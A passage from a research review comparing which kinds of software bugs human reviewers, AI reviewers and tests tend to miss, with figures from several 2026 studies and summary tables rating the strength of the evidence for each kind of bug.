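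Local faults made up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete input handling and errors in the interface that other software uses made up a smaller share. These shares don't measure what fraction of each type the agents caught. An average run reported about 400 cases of missing code for a supported input, nearly as many as the 439 that maintainers fixed. This type's share was low mainly because the agents reported so many bugs of other types, including 916 cases of wrong arithmetic or comparison, against 243 that maintainers fixed.

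The difference may therefore be due as much to the maintainers as to the agents. Maintainers may not have noticed many of the local faults, or may not have thought them worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs reported by agents would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

The researchers suggest that people tend to find bugs when software visibly fails or doesn't match its documentation, while agents find them mainly by reading code. Bugs that appeared only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of the maintainers' bugs and 4.7% of the agents'. Bugs that appeared only when someone looked at the output made up 3.8% and 0.7%. A reviewer who only reads a program will probably also struggle with bugs that appear only in use.

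All 2,457 bugs were in the projects' code at the start, so they had got past any review the projects did. A common type was missing code to handle a supported input. But nobody counted how many similar bugs reviewers had caught earlier, so the figures don't show that this type gets past reviewers more often than others.

### Faults that appear on few inputs

Some bugs affect almost every input, and others almost none. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured this for 73,785 faulty Python programs written by five language models, some of them from deliberately vague or incomplete task descriptions. They defined the difficulty of a fault as

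difficulty = 1 − (number of tests that expose the fault / number of tests)

A faulty program fails a test if its result differs from that of a reference solution. The median program failed about a third of the tests (a difficulty of 0.66). About 16% of the programs failed more than 99% of the tests, and 41% (30,513 programs) failed fewer than a quarter.

A reviewer who runs the program is more likely to miss a difficult fault, meaning one that affects few inputs. If a fault affects a share *s* of inputs, the chance that *k* randomly chosen inputs all miss it is (1 − *s*)^*k*. With three inputs, a reviewer would miss a fault of median difficulty 29% of the time, a fault that affects 5% of inputs 86% of the time, and one that affects 1% of inputs 97% of the time. Real reviewers don't choose inputs at random. Wen and colleagues' students preferred simple ones, so a reviewer can miss even a fault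 that affects most inputs if the program handles the simple ones correctly.

Difficulty also depends on which tests are used. Hamidi and colleagues added tests designed to reveal differences from the reference solution, so a bug that makes a program fail a quarter of their tests might affect a much smaller share of ordinary inputs.

A fault that few tests expose is not necessarily one that a reader misses, because a reader looks at the code and not at a sample of its results. Some examples show how far the two can differ:

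| Fault | Tests that would expose it | Result with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 for any list that contains 7319 | About one random list in 100,000 | Untested, but the odd condition is in plain view |
| Protects passwords with MD5 | No ordinary test of registration | 61% of people found it when told to focus on security |
| Interpolates interest rates in a straight line | Almost any test between two different rates | Claude missed it in all five reviews |
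| Swaps the fuel reserves of jet and piston aircraft | Any test of the required reserve | Three of the four AI tools always missed it |

Tests and reviewers tend to miss some of the same bugs. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 24% of the faulty programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests and 15% of those the tests had caught, a modest difference. Hamidi and colleagues did not study reviewers, so their distribution can't show how strong the link is. Measuring it would require showing reviewers programs of known difficulty without letting them run the code.

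To catch a bug by running a program, someone must also know the right answer for the input that triggers it. Hamidi and colleagues had models write tests for 6,066 of the harder faults. The tests reached the faulty behaviour for 32 to 39% of the faults but reported an error for only about 1 to 2%, depending on how the researchers selected the tests. The expected answers were often wrong, probably because the models had seen the faulty programs and treated their behaviour as correct. A reviewer can make the same mistake by working out the expected answer from the code under review.

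### The evidence for each kind of bug

Omissions are hard to spot because there is no faulty line to see. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire in which 34 practitioners and researchers named misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases as the hardest bugs to diagnose in AI-written code. These answers are opinions, but they agree with the poor results of Guo and colleagues' reviewers when they had only a task and a patch.

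The evidence on hard-to-read code is less clear. The model Wen and colleagues trained wrote more tangled code, and students approved more of its wrong programs, but those programs also passed more of the students' tests. Moon and colleagues found that AI reviewers approved more programs, both correct and wrong, when variable names were meaningless.

The next table compares the kinds of bug. The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't rank the kinds by difficulty.

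| Kind of bug | Who missed it | How researchers knew it was a bug | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaw | 35 to 97% of people, depending on the flaw, when nobody mentioned security | They planted it themselves | Good: two randomised experiments, but only four flaws |
| Broken professional rule | AI tools, in anything from none to all of their reviews | They planted it and knew the rule | Weak: ten hand-picked functions |
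| Small local slip | Claude missed none of five; maintainers left many unfixed | They planted it, or an AI panel confirmed it | Mixed: the large student study measured repair |
| Incomplete input handling or interface error | Agents, which found at most 21% of all the bugs that maintainers fixed | Maintainers later fixed it | Moderate: many bugs, but no verdicts on single programs |
| Fault on rare inputs | Unknown for people who only read the code | The output differed from a reference solution | Good for tests, very weak for readers |
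| Omission in an agent's patch | AI reviewers with only the task and the patch | The patch failed the official tests | Moderate: few patches, and some faulty tests |
| Hard-to-read code | Students, who approved more wrong programs after training | The program failed hidden tests | Weak: several things changed at once |

Classifying bugs by type is uncertain. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o correctly described the symptom, such as a wrong result, for 98.2% of the HumanEval bugs it caught, but correctly identified the type of bug for only 59.1%. Researchers who relied on the reviewer's explanations to classify these bugs would misclassify many of them.

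### How much depends on the bug

A low catch rate for one kind of bug may reflect who reviewed it, how long they took or what they had been told. The 2021 experiment best isolates the effect of the bug itself. Similar people reviewed nearly the same change under the same instructions, and the catch rate ranged from 21% to 65% depending on the flaw. In the 2022 experiment, each person reviewed both flaws. More people found the use of MD5 than the logged password, by 18 percentage points without instructions and 16 points with them.

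Reviewers' instructions affected catch rates about as much as the type of flaw did. Telling reviewers to focus on security raised the catch rate for each flaw in the 2022 study by around 40 percentage points. But the warning in the 2021 study helped far more with SQL injection than with the unchecked quantity. A reminder seems to help mainly people who would recognise the flaw once they looked for it, rather than those who don't know the rule or can't picture the attack.

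The evidence on time is weaker. Reviewers chose how long to spend, and careful people may take longer, so the results don't prove that more time would help. In the 2022 study, reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, and those with longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither factor made a significant difference to whether they caught the use of MD5, perhaps because spotting it depends on already knowing that MD5 is unsafe.

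The effect of experience differs between studies. In the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code often and who thought about vulnerabilities when writing code found more of the flaws. In Chromium OS, however, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a security defect. They may have received harder changes, since the researchers did not control who reviewed what. Reviewers also missed more defects in changes that touched many directories, so some kinds of bug may seem hard to find partly because they occur in large changes.

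Whether an AI reviewer finds a bug can depend much more on the particular bug than on its type. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same projects. Among bugs that maintainers later fixed, other models found those that all nine runs had missed 5% of the time, and those that all nine had found 87% of the time. If only the type of bug mattered, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Different models therefore tend to find and miss the same bugs, and knowing a bug's type, such as "wrong comparison", does little to predict whether they will miss it.
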